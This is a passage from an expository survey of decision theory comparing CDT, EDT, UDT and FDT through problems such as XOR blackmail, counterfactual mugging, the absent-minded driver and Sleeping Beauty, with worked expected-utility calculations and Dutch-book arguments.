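where V(π | x) is the expected utility of following π given that the agent observes x. In XOR blackmail, the letter comes with probability 0.99 under the policy of paying and 0.01 under the policy of refusing. Once the letter is in her hand, the agent looks only at the term for the letter, and drops its probability. She compares −$1,000 with −$1,000,000. She ignores the fact that payers get the letter far more often, and that if no letter comes, a payer has termites and a refuser doesn't.

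Usually this neglect is harmless. A doctor's plan for a positive test result doesn't affect whether the test comes back positive, or how the patient fares if it comes back negative. She can therefore find the best policy by choosing the best response to each result separately. This method fails when the probability of an observation, P(x | π), depends on the policy π, or when how an agent would respond to one observation affects what happens if she makes a different one.

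Soares and Fallenstein argue that agents should therefore choose policies. Such an agent can always pick the policy that an updating agent would follow, but an updating agent can't always follow the best policy. So choosing policies is never worse than updating, and sometimes better, as measured by the agent's prior credences. An opponent will ask why an agent who has read the letter should still use prior credences she no longer holds.

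### Dynamic inconsistency and precommitment

In the desert, the hitchhiker wants to pay on arrival, but once she reaches the city she doesn't, although she values the same things throughout. Decision theorists call this dynamic inconsistency, and it differs from an ordinary change of mind. Someone who plans a picnic and stays home because it rains is still following a plan she approved of all along, which was to go only if it was dry. The hitchhiker planned to pay if she reached the city, and she rejects that plan after learning only that she has reached it.

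An agent who follows CDT can make inconsistent choices at different times even if she learns nothing relevant between them. Soares and Fallenstein describe an agent that can rewrite its own decision procedure and will soon play a prisoner's dilemma against a copy of itself, where mutual cooperation is worth 2 to each and mutual defection 1. Before the copying, CDT recommends rewriting the procedure to cooperate, because the copy will inherit the change. After the copying, CDT recommends leaving the procedure alone, because a change in one player no longer affects the other, and both will then defect. Soares and Fallenstein therefore think that choosing by policies would fix only part of what is wrong with CDT, which also needs to take account of logical connections between copies.

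Yudkowsky and Soares turn the inconsistency into an argument for leaving the thousand in the transparent box.

1. With enough warning, a follower of EDT or CDT would bind herself to leaving it.
2. If it is rational to bind oneself to an act, it is also rational to perform the act without being bound.
3. So it is rational to leave the thousand.

They add that binding oneself takes foresight and may cost money, while an agent who predictably acts as she would have bound herself to act gets the same benefit without needing either.

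Causal decision theorists reject the second premise. The hitchhiker has a reason to bind herself in the desert, because doing so gets her a lift, but no reason to pay in the city, where paying gets her nothing. Parfit (2001) makes a similar point against the philosopher David Gauthier in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*. He imagines two people on a desert island who can't deceive each other, one of whom tries to enslave the other by threatening to explode a bomb. It might be better for the victim to be disposed to ignore threats, but Parfit denies that this would show that it is rational to act on the disposition. Schwarz calls it "standard lore" in decision theory that being irrational is sometimes better for the agent.

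Yudkowsky and Soares report that Burgess and Joyce, both causal decision theorists, regard this kind of inconsistency over time as rational. Yudkowsky and Soares would rather reserve "rational" for procedures that the best theory of choice endorses, and they expect a correct theory to endorse its own use. CDT fails that test because it recommends that an agent who expects to meet predictors stop following it.

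That failure doesn't refute CDT, because a causal decision theorist can hold both that her theory is right about which acts are best and that some people would do better if others expected them to act differently. But a hitchhiker who follows CDT will die in the desert unless she finds some way to bind herself. Someone who wants a theory of what sort of agent to be, as well as of what to do next, has good reason to look beyond CDT.

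### Paying not to know

Economists commonly hold that a rational agent should never expect free information to make her worse off, because she can ignore it if it doesn't help. Followers of EDT break this rule. In *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, Isaacs and Levinstein (2024) describe a Newcomb problem in which the experimenters will show the agent what is in the opaque box before she chooses, unless she pays them $1. The predictor foresees both whether she will pay and how many boxes she will take.

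An agent who knows that she follows EDT also knows that if she looks inside, she will take both boxes whatever she sees. With a 99% accurate predictor, she therefore expects $11,000 if she looks. If she doesn't look, she will take one box and expect $990,000. So she pays the dollar to avoid looking, and would pay up to $979,000. She would also pay for a blindfold in the version with transparent boxes.

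Yudkowsky and Soares find this alarming, and they see it as an advantage of FDT that its followers never need to avoid information. The argument is stronger against EDT than against CDT. Once the boxes are ready, a follower of CDT takes both whether or not she can see inside, so a blindfold wouldn't change her choice.

The economic rule assumes that nobody treats the agent differently because of what she knows. A bank clerk who can't lie is safer if he doesn't know the combination to the vault, and his wish not to learn it isn't irrational, since he can't stop robbers from threatening people who know combinations. A follower of EDT could say that the predictor puts her in the same position, but she could look into the box and still take only one box, so she is protecting herself against her own later choice. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that neither this argument nor the one from precommitment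 would be very convincing if the agents who act on them didn't also end up with more money.

### John and the red light

Isaacs and Levinstein describe another case, in which a follower of EDT pays to change what she will see even though no later choice depends on it. Kidnappers toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they will let John go unharmed, and if it lands tails, they will torture him. Before he finds out, he goes through two rounds in a cell, and in each round a light flashes red or green. It flashes red 90% of the time if the coin landed tails and 10% of the time if it landed heads. Whenever John sees red, he may pay $1 to rig the device so that any later flash will be red. The kidnappers then erase his memory of the round. John now sees red, and he is sure that he makes the same choice every time he does.

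Paying can't change how the coin landed. But suppose 1,000 people in John's position always refuse and another 1,000 always pay.

| | People the kidnappers torture | Red flashes seen by people facing torture | Red flashes seen by people who will go free | Share of red flashes that mean torture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always refuse | 500 | 900 | 100 | 90% |
| Always pay | 500 | 945 | 145 | 86.7% |

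The rigged flashes carry no information, so they dilute the bad news. John's credence that he faces torture is about 0.867 given that he pays and 0.9 given that he refuses. EDT therefore recommends paying if avoiding torture is worth more than about $60 to him.

Isaacs and Levinstein think that this case, unlike Newcomb's problem, supports Lewis's charge that EDT recommends managing the news, since CDT and FDT agree that John shouldn't pay. They think XOR blackmail supports the charge too, but it requires an exotic predictor, whereas John only has to predict himself in the ordinary way, from knowing how he tends to behave. Knowing his desires wouldn't change EDT's advice, because what matters is whether he actually pays. They grant that a ratification requirement would plausibly change that advice, but they distrust such requirements, which sometimes rule out every option.

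They compare John to a woman who gets migraines and receives a warning from a biotech company the day before each one. For an extra fee, the company will also send false warnings at random, which makes each warning less alarming. Under EDT, she wouldn't buy the false warnings in advance, since they wouldn't change her risk of migraines. But once she receives a warning, learning that she had bought them would be good news. John pays now to get evidence that he paid before.

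One objection draws on the view, held by some philosophers, that John should treat "I see red now" as evidence only that red comes up at least once. His credence in torture is then about 0.84 whether or not he pays, so EDT recommends keeping the dollar. Isaacs and Levinstein answer by making one of the two flashes bright and the other dim, in random order, so that John never has the same experience twice. Both views then give the figures in the table. For readers who think that an agent with memory loss is already irrational, they replace John's two rounds with a pair of twins who are sure to choose alike.

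The case also undermines the claim that followers of EDT do better. The kidnappers torture payers exactly as often as refusers, and payers also lose money. Payers do better only in the rate of torture per red flash, which is lower because they cause extra red flashes. Isaacs and Levinstein adapt the argument from riches to this case. They argue that refusing has the higher average payoff and everyone can see this, so EDT recommends an option known to be worse. A follower of EDT who uses the argument from riches to defend one-boxing has no obvious way to resist it here.

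The objection applies to an agent who conditions on the flash before choosing. If John had compared the two policies before the first round, conditioning on each in turn, he would have given torture a probability of 0.5 under both. Paying would have cost him $1.09 on average and refusing would have cost him nothing, so he would have refused.

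## How does updateless decision theory choose?

John would have kept his dollar if he had settled on a policy before the first flash. Doing the same would have saved the hitchhiker in the desert and spared the victim of XOR blackmail a payment. Updateless decision theory (UDT) applies this to every choice. The agent follows the policy that is best according to its prior, whatever it has seen since. Wei Dai first proposed UDT in 2009, in a version in which the agent chooses one output of a computer program at a time. Dai added policies in 2010, after finding a simple problem that the first version gets wrong.

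### Choosing what a program returns

In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, Dai (2009) asks the reader to imagine being an AI's decision algorithm, a program S. S receives an input X, which contains all the agent's memories and sensory data, and has to return an output Y. Dai then asks what would follow if S returned Y on input X instead of some other output Z.

Any program that runs S on X as one of its steps will receive Y. Choosing Y can also affect programs less directly. A program might run S′, which has different code from S but always gives the same output, so choosing Y also determines what S′ returns. Or S′ might match S only in part, for example by always returning the first character of S's output. Dai treats the physical universe as one very large program that runs S wherever the agent makes a decision. If a predictor in that universe simulates the agent, the program also runs S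 in the simulation.

The agent may not know which program describes its universe, so it considers a list of candidates. McAllister, in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, states the rule formally. Let E be a list of complete histories, one for each candidate program. Let M(X, Y, E) be the probability that the programs would have those histories if S returned Y on input X, and let U(E) be the utility of the whole list. Then

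EU_X(Y) = Σ M(X, Y, E) × U(E)

where the sum runs over every possible list of histories. S returns the Y for which this number is largest.

In the simplest case, U(E) is a weighted average of the utilities of the histories, where each history's weight is the agent's prior credence that the program producing it describes the universe. The input X never changes these weights. An agent that updated would give zero weight to every program in which it couldn't have received X and scale up the other weights. S uses X only to find where its output will make a difference. It can skip any program that doesn't depend on that output, because such a program adds the same amount to the value of every Y.

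The difficult part is M, which Dai calls a "mathematical intuition". It has to give sensible probabilities for what would happen if S returned an output that it may not return. Dai assumes that the agent has such a subroutine, and lists uncertainty about mathematics as an open problem. Another open problem is how to translate an agent's preferences about the physical world into preferences about what programs do.

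### Counterfactual mugging

Dai's first example is a problem called counterfactual mugging. An honest predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, she asks the agent for $100. If it lands tails, she gives the agent $10,000, but only if she predicts that the agent would have paid on heads. The coin has landed heads, and she is asking for the money.

An agent that follows EDT or CDT conditions on heads. If it started with $100, it compares having nothing left with having $100 left, and refuses to pay. Dai writes the situation as a short program that runs once for heads and once for tails, with equal weight on the two runs. If the predictor is never wrong, the balances are as follows.

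| What S returns on heads | Balance after heads | Balance after tails | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | $0 | $10,100 | $5,050 |
| Refuse | $100 | $100 | $100 |

An agent that follows UDT therefore pays. It knows that the coin landed heads, but it still gives a weight of one half to the run in which the coin lands tails, and what happens in that run depends on what S returns on heads.

The predictor doesn't need to be especially good. Paying costs the agent $100 in half of the cases, or $50 on average. Each percentage point added to the chance of a favourable forecast is worth 0.5 × 0.01 × $10,000 = $50. So paying is better if returning "pay" raises that chance by more than one percentage point.

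EDT and CDT would both agree to pay if asked early enough. The LessWrong wiki's entry *Updateless Decision Theory* works out how early, using a predictor that scans the agent and later runs a simulation from the scan. Before the scan, an agent that follows CDT would commit to paying, because that would change what the simulation does. Between the scan and the result of the toss, it would refuse, because it now treats the forecast as fixed and expects only to lose $50 on average. An agent that follows EDT would agree at any time before it learns how the coin landed, provided it thinks its choice is strongly correlated with the simulation's. An agent that follows UDT would agree to pay at every stage.

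### Bayesian predictions without updating

Dai uses an example to answer the objection that an agent that never updates can't learn. Someone draws balls one at a time, without replacement, from an urn of five red and five white balls. Before each draw, the agent states a probability p that the next ball is red. It scores log₂ p if the ball is red and log₂(1 − p) if it is white. These scores are never above zero, and an agent gets the highest average score by stating the true probabilities.

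Here X is the list of colours so far. Suppose the agent has seen one red ball. What S returns on that input matters only for orders of drawing that begin with red, and in 4/9 of those the second ball is red too. The orders that begin with white contribute the same amount whatever S returns here, so they don't affect the comparison. S therefore maximises

4/9 × log₂ p + 5/9 × log₂(1 − p)

which is highest at p = 4/9. That is also the answer an agent would get by conditioning on the red ball, but S has kept every order of drawing in its calculation with its original weight.

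In Dai's sample run, the balls come out red, red, white, white, red, red, red, white, white, white. The agent's probabilities for red are 0.5, 0.44, 0.375, 0.43, 0.5, 0.4, 0.25 and then zero for the last three draws, and its total score is −7.98. Predicting this way gives the same total for any order of the balls. An agent that ignored the draws and always predicted 0.5 would score −10.

An agent can respond to evidence without updating its credences, because its policy can assign different actions to different observations. Updating is harmless in the urn example but not in counterfactual mugging, where what the agent does on heads determines what it receives on tails.

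### Two copies that must choose differently

Dai's first version treats each input separately, and in 2010 he found a case where this goes wrong. Someone copies an agent and gives the copies the numbers 1 and 2. Each copy sees its own number and chooses A or B without communicating. Each gets $10 if they choose different letters and nothing if they choose the same one.

Copy 1 runs S on the input "1" and has to work out what its output implies about S's output on the input "2". If it assumes the other copy will match it, A and B both look worthless. If it assumes the other copy will do the opposite, A and B look equally good, so it might as well return A. But copy 2 reasons the same way and also returns A, so both get nothing.

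A designer could fix the program by giving it a mathematical intuition on which copy 1 is sure to choose A and copy 2 is sure to choose B, whatever the other does. Each copy would then choose correctly. But the designer would have to solve the problem first and build in the solution. An agent needs a general method that also works on problems its designer hasn't considered.

Dai's repair, UDT1.1, puts the input aside at first and compares whole policies. A policy f assigns an output to every possible input, and in McAllister's notation its value is

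EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) × U(E)

The only change is that M now gives the probability of the histories if S implemented the whole of f. The program finds the best policy, f*, before reading its input X, then returns f*(X). The copies compare four policies.

| Copy 1 | Copy 2 | Each copy gets |
|---|---|---|
| A | A | $0 |
| B | B | $0 |
| A | B | $10 |
| B | A | $10 |

Two policies tie for best. Since both copies run the same program, they break the tie the same way, for example by taking the first policy on the list. Copy 1 then returns A and copy 2 returns B.

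The wiki entry has a version with a coin instead of copies. The agent sees how the coin landed and chooses $10 or $20, but gets nothing if a simulation of it that saw the other side would have chosen differently. Under the first version of UDT, if the agent treats the simulation's choice as independent of its own, it takes the $10 whenever its credence that the simulation takes the $20 is below one third. Under UDT1.1, the agent compares policies and always takes the $20, because the best policy is to take it on both sides.

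There are many more policies than actions. With two actions and ten possible observations, an agent has 1,024 policies to compare, so nobody could follow UDT1.1 literally outside small examples. McAllister notes that the program needs to compare them only once, as long as it stores the result.

The repair also relies on both copies having the same program and preferences. Agents with different programs can't count on one another to pick the same policy from a tie. Dai took the example as a warning that if reasoning about logical correlations doesn't let an agent coordinate with its own copy, it is unlikely to be enough for agents that want different things.

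### How FDT uses an observation

An agent that follows FDT also keeps its prior credences when it observes something. A CDT agent that sees x conditions on x, whereas an FDT agent uses the observation to choose which variable to intervene on. Its graph has a separate node for its decision function's output on each observation, and when it sees x, it intervenes on the node for x.

Yudkowsky and Soares apply this to Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes. The agent's graph has one node for what her function returns when box B is full and another for what it returns when box B is empty. The prediction depends on the first node and determines whether box B is full, and therefore which of the two nodes controls her action.

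Suppose that she sees a full box. She intervenes on the node for a full box and leaves the other alone. Let q be her credence that she would take both boxes on seeing an empty one, which would get her $1,000 instead of nothing. With a 99% accurate predictor, the two outputs are worth

One box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × q × $1,000 = $990,000 + $10q

Two boxes: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × q × $1,000 = $10,010 + $990q

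She would in fact take both boxes if box B were empty, so q should be 1, and the values are $990,010 and $11,000. But one-boxing is worth more whatever q is, so she leaves the thousand behind. (Yudkowsky and Soares misprint the $10,010. The formula that they give for this case also includes the observation of a full box, which would favour taking both boxes, but their calculation correctly leaves it out.)

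This calculation is odd because she can see a million dollars while working out what she would get if the box were empty. She supposes, as in the original problem, that the forecast changes along with her function's output, though she doesn't doubt that the box is full. If her function's output for a full box were "two boxes", she would probably be facing an empty box, and that output would have no effect on what she did.

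The same method makes her pay in counterfactual mugging. She intervenes on the node for what her function returns on heads, and the predictor's forecast depends on that node. The values are again $5,050 and $100.

FDT as Yudkowsky and Soares define it sets one output at a time, like Dai's first version, so it would have similar trouble with the numbered copies. In a note, they say they prefer a version that chooses between policies, and that the difference matters in some problems with several agents.

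The main remaining difference between FDT and UDT is how the agent supposes that its function returns a particular output. FDT intervenes on a graph, whereas Dai hopes that conditioning will be enough once there is a good account of uncertainty about mathematics. In a comment on Stastny (2023), *Disentangling four motivations for acting in accordance with UDT*, Dai explains that he declined to co-author the FDT paper because he thinks logical counterfactuals may be unnecessary and didn't want to endorse a theory that depends on them. He doesn't object to people calling FDT a version of UDT.

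### Two separate questions

Christiano has argued that CDT, EDT and UDT differ on two separate questions, so it is a mistake to describe them as steps along a single line, as people sometimes do. One question is whether the agent should update on its observations before choosing. The other is whether it should suppose an act by conditioning or by intervening. Combining the possible answers gives four theories.

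| Theory | Newcomb's problem | Transparent boxes, both full | XOR blackmail | Counterfactual mugging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EDT: updates and conditions | One box | Both boxes | Pay | Refuse |
| CDT: updates and intervenes | Both boxes | Both boxes | Refuse | Refuse |
| UDT: keeps its prior and conditions | One box | One box | Refuse | Pay |
| FDT: keeps its prior and intervenes | One box | One box | Refuse | Pay |

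FDT and UDT, the last two rows, agree on all four problems but can choose differently in others. In the version of Newcomb's problem where the predictor relies on old school reports, FDT takes both boxes, but UDT would take one box if the agent's prior still linked the reports to what its program returns.

FDT also differs from CDT in a way the table doesn't show, which is that it intervenes on the decision function instead of the physical act. An agent that stopped updating but still intervened on physical events would take both boxes in the original Newcomb's problem, because it has no observation there to set aside. It would also refuse to pay in counterfactual mugging if the predictor had scanned it before it could choose a policy. So giving up updating doesn't by itself solve the problems that made people doubt CDT.

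Updatelessness matters for threats even if the agent's influence on other people is entirely causal. In the wiki entry's example, Alice says she will hunt Bob down if he steals from her, and he steals a small amount anyway. Suppose the theft costs her $100 and carrying out the threat would cost another $500. Under both EDT and CDT, she lets it go once the theft has happened. But suppose Bob steals from half of the people who would let it go and only 2% of those who would retaliate. A policy of letting it go then costs her $50 on average, while a policy of retaliating costs 0.02 × $600 = $12. Under UDT, she therefore retaliates.

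Game theorists already recognise that if Alice is ready to retaliate and Bob leaves her alone, their strategies can form an equilibrium, in which neither player gains by being the only one to change strategy. They usually exclude this equilibrium by requiring each player's strategy to be the best one from every point in the game onwards, including points the players never reach, but UDT drops that requirement.

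Christiano thinks the argument over updating is largely about words. He expects a causal decision theorist to agree that we shouldn't build an artificial agent that follows CDT, since building one would have bad effects. The remaining dispute is whether to call the updateless act "right" or to call it a wrong act that a well-designed agent would perform. For his own decisions, he ignores most of this and uses an approximation, considering both the effects of an act and the effects of other people having expected it. For example, someone deciding whether to reveal a secret should take into account that a person known for revealing secrets wouldn't have heard it.

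### Reasons to act updatelessly

Most people who think about UDT already update, and the updateless act is often worse by their current credences. Stastny asks what could persuade such a person to act as UDT recommends. He finds four motives, which don't all justify the same behaviour.

Commitment is the most familiar of these. An agent that follows EDT or CDT can foresee that it will meet predictors, and can resolve now to act in whatever way it would have wanted to commit to beforehand. It can't list every problem in advance, so it makes one general commitment that covers them all. Researchers call the result "Son of EDT" or "Son of CDT". This approach needs no new theory of rational action, but it works only from the moment of the commitment. If the first thing an agent ever experiences is a predictor asking it for $100, it has made no commitment and so has no reason of this kind to pay.

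The two "sons" also differ from each other if the predictor made her forecast before the agent committed itself. Son of CDT refuses to pay, because the commitment can't have caused the forecast. Son of EDT may pay, because making the commitment was evidence of what she had forecast.

*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* presents this motive as something like cooperating with your past self, and places it outside decision theory. This comparison makes paying the $100 look less absurd, since people often keep to plans that no longer suit them. DiGiovanni, in *Against dynamic consistency*, denies that a person at different times is a single decision-maker. The view comes from the philosopher Brian Hedden, who judges an agent's rationality at each moment separately. If Hedden is right, an agent that resolves to pay and later refuses has not been irrational at any moment.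 It would still have a practical reason to bind itself if it could, but merely resolving to pay would give its later self no reason to do so.

Someone might instead care about what happens in the world where the coin landed tails, perhaps because she thinks this world really exists and somebody very like her lives there. If she pays $100 here, that person gets $10,000 there, so paying is worthwhile if she cares even slightly more than one hundredth as much about money there as about money here. This motive doesn't depend on any earlier commitment, so it can lead even an agent whose life began with the request for $100 to pay. But it doesn't lead an ordinary follower of CDT to pay, because paying in one world has no causal effect in the other. It also seems to fail when the other world is logically impossible, and Stastny finds it nonsensical to care about what happens in such worlds.

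The agent may also suspect that it is inside the predictor's simulation, and that its answer will decide whether the real agent gets $10,000. If it wants the real agent to have the money, a credence of about 1% that it is simulated is enough to make paying worthwhile. This works even for CDT, because what the simulation does causes the predictor to pay. Stastny sees several complications:

- The predictor would be telling the simulated agent that the coin had landed heads when it hadn't, although the problem describes her as honest.
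- A simulation of a very complex agent would be expensive, and a cheaper, rougher one might behave differently from the original.
- The predictor could simulate a version of the agent with different goals, which would have no wish to enrich the original.

The last complication mainly affects agents that follow CDT. An agent that conditions on its own choice may still have a reason to pay, because that choice is evidence of what the version with different goals chooses.

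People can also arrive at UDT by elimination, rejecting CDT because it recommends taking both boxes and EDT because it recommends paying in XOR blackmail. Stastny doubts that failing to pay in counterfactual mugging is a good reason to reject a theory, since whether the payer has won or lost depends on the standpoint from which one judges. For him, the most compelling reason to abandon updating theories is that they need a way to assign credences to being one copy or another, and the available ways lead to trouble. UDT avoids this problem, but it needs a prior, and neither Dai's formula nor McAllister's specifies which one.

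Dai came to the theory partly by this route. *List of Problems That Motivated UDT* (2012) includes Newcomb's problem and the prisoner's dilemma, along with the questions of how to choose if every possible world exists, how to design an agent that cares about the world and not just its sensory inputs, and what an agent should believe when it can't tell where or when it is. *Another attempt to explain UDT* gives Dai's answer to the last question as "You're all your copies at once." Its example is someone who wakes without knowing whether it is Monday or Tuesday. Until she finds out, she can act as if there were no fact about which day it is.

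## How should an agent choose when it may be one of several copies?

An agent that follows EDT or CDT needs a credence that it is each of the copies, and a credence that works well with one theory can work badly with the other. The copies can also be one person on two occasions that she can't tell apart because she has forgotten the first.

### The absent-minded driver

Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, describe a driver planning her trip home from a bar. The highway has two exits. The first leads to a disastrous area, worth 0, and the second leads home, worth 4. If she drives past both, she will spend the night in a motel, worth 1. The exits look the same, and when she reaches one she won't remember whether she has already passed another. *absent minded driver dilemma* points out that nobody is predicting her, so any trouble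 she gets into comes from her own choices.

She can't plan to pass the first exit and take the second, because any rule she adopts will apply at both. Always leaving gets her 0 and always driving on gets her 1. She can do better by choosing at random. If she drives on with probability p at each exit, her plan is worth

V(p) = (1 − p) × 0 + p(1 − p) × 4 + p² × 1 = 4p − 3p²

This is highest when 4 − 6p = 0, so the best plan is to drive on with probability 2/3, which has an expected payoff of 4/3.

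Now she reaches an exit, as she knew she would. Under her plan she always comes to the first exit, and she comes to the second on two trips out of three, so her credence that this is the first should be 1 / (1 + 2/3) = 3/5. Suppose she reconsiders p and assumes that her new choice will also apply at any later exit. If she is at the first exit, p is worth 4p − 3p² as before. If she is at the second, it is worth p × 1 + (1 − p) × 4 = 4 − 3p. She therefore maximises

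3/5 × (4p − 3p²) + 2/5 × (4 − 3p)

and the best p is now 1/3. By her calculation, switching is worth 1.8 and keeping to the plan is worth 1.6. But if she switched on every trip, she would average 1 instead of 4/3.

Her new plan isn't stable either. If she drives on less often, she reaches the second exit less often, so she should be more confident that she is at the first, which is a reason to drive on more. The only stable plan is p = 4/9, which is worth about 1.19. A strict follower of EDT would also treat p as evidence about which exit she is at. She would choose a p of about 0.53, which is worth about 1.28, still less than the best plan.

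Piccione and Rubinstein find this paradoxical because two sensible principles conflict. The first is that a person who has chosen the best plan needn't reconsider it unless her information or tastes change. The second is that she should always maximise expected utility given her beliefs.

### Counting one choice twice

We can see the mistake by considering a small increase in p from 2/3. Driving on at the first exit is worth 2 more than leaving there, because she then has a 1/3 chance of getting 4 and a 2/3 chance of getting 1. Driving on at the second exit gets her 3 less than leaving, but she reaches it on only two-thirds of trips, so the average loss is 2 per trip. The gain and the loss cancel, which is why 2/3 is the best plan.

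The driver who thinks her choice fixes what she does at both exits counts the loss from driving past the second exit twice, once when she supposes she is at the first exit and again when she supposes she is at the second. She counts the gain from passing the first exit only once, so driving on looks worse than it is.

A driver who holds fixed what she does at the other exit avoids double counting. Suppose she drives on with probability p = 2/3. Her expected payoff is then 2/5 × 4 = 1.6 if she leaves here and 3/5 × 2 + 2/5 × 1 = 1.6 if she drives on. Since the two are equal, she has no reason to change p, and 2/3 is the only value for which this is true. CDT treats the problem this way, at least when she has no way to bind herself for later.

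EDT can also reach the right answer if the driver forms her credences differently. She could give each possible trip the probability she gave it in the bar, and split that probability equally among the exits the trip reaches. Reaching an exit then doesn't change her credences about how the trip will end, so the expected payoff of each p is still 4p − 3p², as it was before she set out. In *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox*, Piccione and Rubinstein (1997) credit this observation to Grove and Halpern.

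Researchers who study such problems now treat the two combinations as standard. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2023) pairs CDT with "generalized thirding", the rule that gave the credence of 3/5, and EDT with "generalized double halving". *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (2026) uses CDT with a compatible rule for beliefs in its algorithms for absent-minded agents.

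Aumann, Hart and Perry, in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, deny that there is a paradox. They hold that the driver controls only what she does at her current exit. Piccione and Rubinstein reply that she will face identical circumstances at the next exit. They ask, as an evidential decision theorist would, what "mysterious psychic process" would let her treat a change of mind now as no evidence about what she will do then.

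Holding the other choice fixed can also trap an agent in a bad plan. In another of Piccione and Rubinstein's examples, someone chooses left or right, forgets which she chose, and then chooses again. Going right both times is best. But if she expects to go left both times, she has no reason to change either choice, because changing only one wouldn't improve the outcome.

### Sleeping Beauty

The Sleeping Beauty problem at first involves no choices, only a question about what the agent should believe. Experimenters put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her on Monday only. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday and again on Tuesday, after erasing her memory of Monday. She knows all this. When she wakes, what should her credence in heads be?

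Halfers say that Sleeping Beauty's credence in heads should be 1/2 when she wakes. That was her credence on Sunday, and she learns nothing about the coin by waking, since she knew she would wake at least once however it landed. Thirders say her credence should be 1/3, because if the experimenters repeated the procedure many times, about a third of her wakings would follow heads.

The philosopher Adam Elga defended the thirder answer with a different argument. If Beauty learns that it is Monday, her credence in heads should be 1/2, because the experimenters could just as well toss the coin on Monday night. If she learns that the coin landed tails, she should think Monday and Tuesday equally likely. So the three possible wakings are equally likely, and only one of them follows heads. Lewis defended the halfer answer and accepted that Beauty should raise her credence in heads to 2/3 when she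 learns that it is Monday. That is hard to believe if the coin has not been tossed yet. "Double halfers" keep the credence at 1/2 both before and after she learns the day, but they have to give up the usual rule for updating.

### Betting on each waking

How Beauty should bet does not by itself settle what her credence in tails should be. Suppose that every time she wakes, someone offers her a coupon that pays £1 if the coin landed tails. The most she should pay depends both on her credence and on whether she treats buying this coupon as evidence that she buys one at the other waking. For a price of x pounds, the calculations are as follows.

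| Credence in heads | Decision theory | Expected gain from buying | Highest price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | CDT | 1/2 × (1 − x) − 1/2 × x | 50p |
| 1/3 | CDT | 2/3 × (1 − x) − 1/3 × x | 67p |
| 1/2 | EDT | 1/2 × 2(1 − x) − 1/2 × x | 67p |
| 1/3 | EDT | 2/3 × 2(1 − x) − 1/3 × x | 80p |

If Beauty could choose on Sunday what to pay at every waking, she would pay up to 67p, since tails would get her two coupons. A thirder who follows CDT and a halfer who follows EDT agree with that plan, because the thirder doubles the weight of tails in her credence and the halfer doubles it in her payoff. So nobody can infer her credence from the price she pays. A thirder who follows EDT doubles the weight of tails in both her credence and her payoff, which is the same mistake the absent-minded driver makes.

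The other two combinations lose money for certain. *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists* (Conitzer, 2015) explains a Dutch book that the philosopher Christopher Hitchcock devised against halfers. On Sunday a bookmaker sells Beauty a bet that costs $15 and pays $30 on tails. Each time she wakes, he sells her another that costs $10 and pays $20 on heads. A halfer who follows CDT thinks each bet is fair, so she would want them all if the terms were slightly better. On heads she loses $15 and wins $10, and on tails she wins $15 and loses $10 twice, so she loses $5 either way.

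A halfer who follows EDT turns down the second bet because she expects to win $10 on heads and lose $20 on tails. But a thirder who follows EDT is vulnerable to a different Dutch book. She is willing to pay 75p for the coupon each time she wakes. If she also takes a bet on Sunday that wins her 62p on heads and costs her 60p on tails, she loses 13p overall if the coin lands heads and 10p if it lands tails.

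Briggs proved that the two remaining combinations are safe from Dutch books like these. The proof doesn't cover schemes that use a predictor, such as the sale of boxes that takes money from followers of CDT. Because of Briggs's result, some halfers thought they could answer Hitchcock by adopting EDT.

### Conitzer's coloured rooms

Conitzer found a case in which that answer fails. In it, Beauty always wakes on both days, again with no memory of Monday on Tuesday, and on waking she learns only the colour of her room. One coin determines whether Monday's room is white or black. A second coin determines whether Tuesday's room is grey or the opposite of Monday's.

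Before the experiment, a bookmaker offers her a bet that costs $20 and pays $42 if the second coin lands "grey". Whenever she wakes in a white or black room, he offers her a bet that costs $24 and pays $33 if the second coin lands "opposite".

| | Second coin lands "grey" | Second coin lands "opposite" |
|---|---|---|
| Bet before the experiment | +$22 | −$20 |
| Bets in white and black rooms | −$24 | +$9 and +$9 |
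| Total | −$2 | −$2 |

The first bet is worth $1 on average, so Beauty takes it whichever theory she follows. Suppose she then wakes in a white room. It could be Monday with a grey room to follow, Monday with a black room to follow, or Tuesday after a black room. Halfers and thirders agree that these are equally likely, because in each case she wakes in a white room exactly once. Her credence in "opposite" is therefore 2/3.

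Under CDT, she values the second bet at 2/3 × $33 − $24 = −$2 and refuses it. Under EDT, she reasons that a black room would give her no reason to choose differently, so if she accepts here, she also accepts there. She expects 2/3 × $18 − 1/3 × $24 = $4, so she accepts, does the same in a black room, and is then certain to lose $2.

Conitzer attributes the loss to a case that Beauty leaves out. When she works out what she would gain by accepting in black rooms, she ignores the case where Monday's room is black and Tuesday's is grey, because she can see that her own room is white. But that is the only case where accepting in a black room loses her money. In the original problem, the halfer's low credence in tails made up for counting the payoff twice. Here her wakings are similar enough that she chooses the same way in both, but she can tell them apart, so her credences no longer make up for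 the double counting.

She could avoid the loss by denying that her choice in a white room is evidence about her choice in a black one. Conitzer thinks this is unreasonable unless she has a special reason to think that colour affects her decisions. If we see Kim being kind to someone on her left, we expect her to be kind to people on her right too. The evidence doesn't have to be conclusive, because with the figures in the table, EDT recommends the bet as long as accepting in one room raises the chance that she accepts in the other by more than a third.

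A Dutch book counts seriously against a bettor only if the bookmaker knows no more than the bettor does. Hitchcock had described one against thirders in which the second bet is offered only on Mondays, but a Beauty who knew that rule would infer the day from the offer and decline the bet. Conitzer's bookmaker could go through the experiment alongside Beauty, with his own memory erased, and still make his offers, and she would lose even if he told her the whole scheme in advance.

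Conitzer's argument doesn't require memory loss. He replaces Beauty with two psychological twins who share a bank account, one for the white room and one for the black, and they lose the same $2. He grants that a sure loss is less clearly irrational for two people than for one, though these twins want exactly the same thing. He also accepts that his argument doesn't apply to cases involving predictors or lesions, so a follower of EDT might restrict her theory to those cases.

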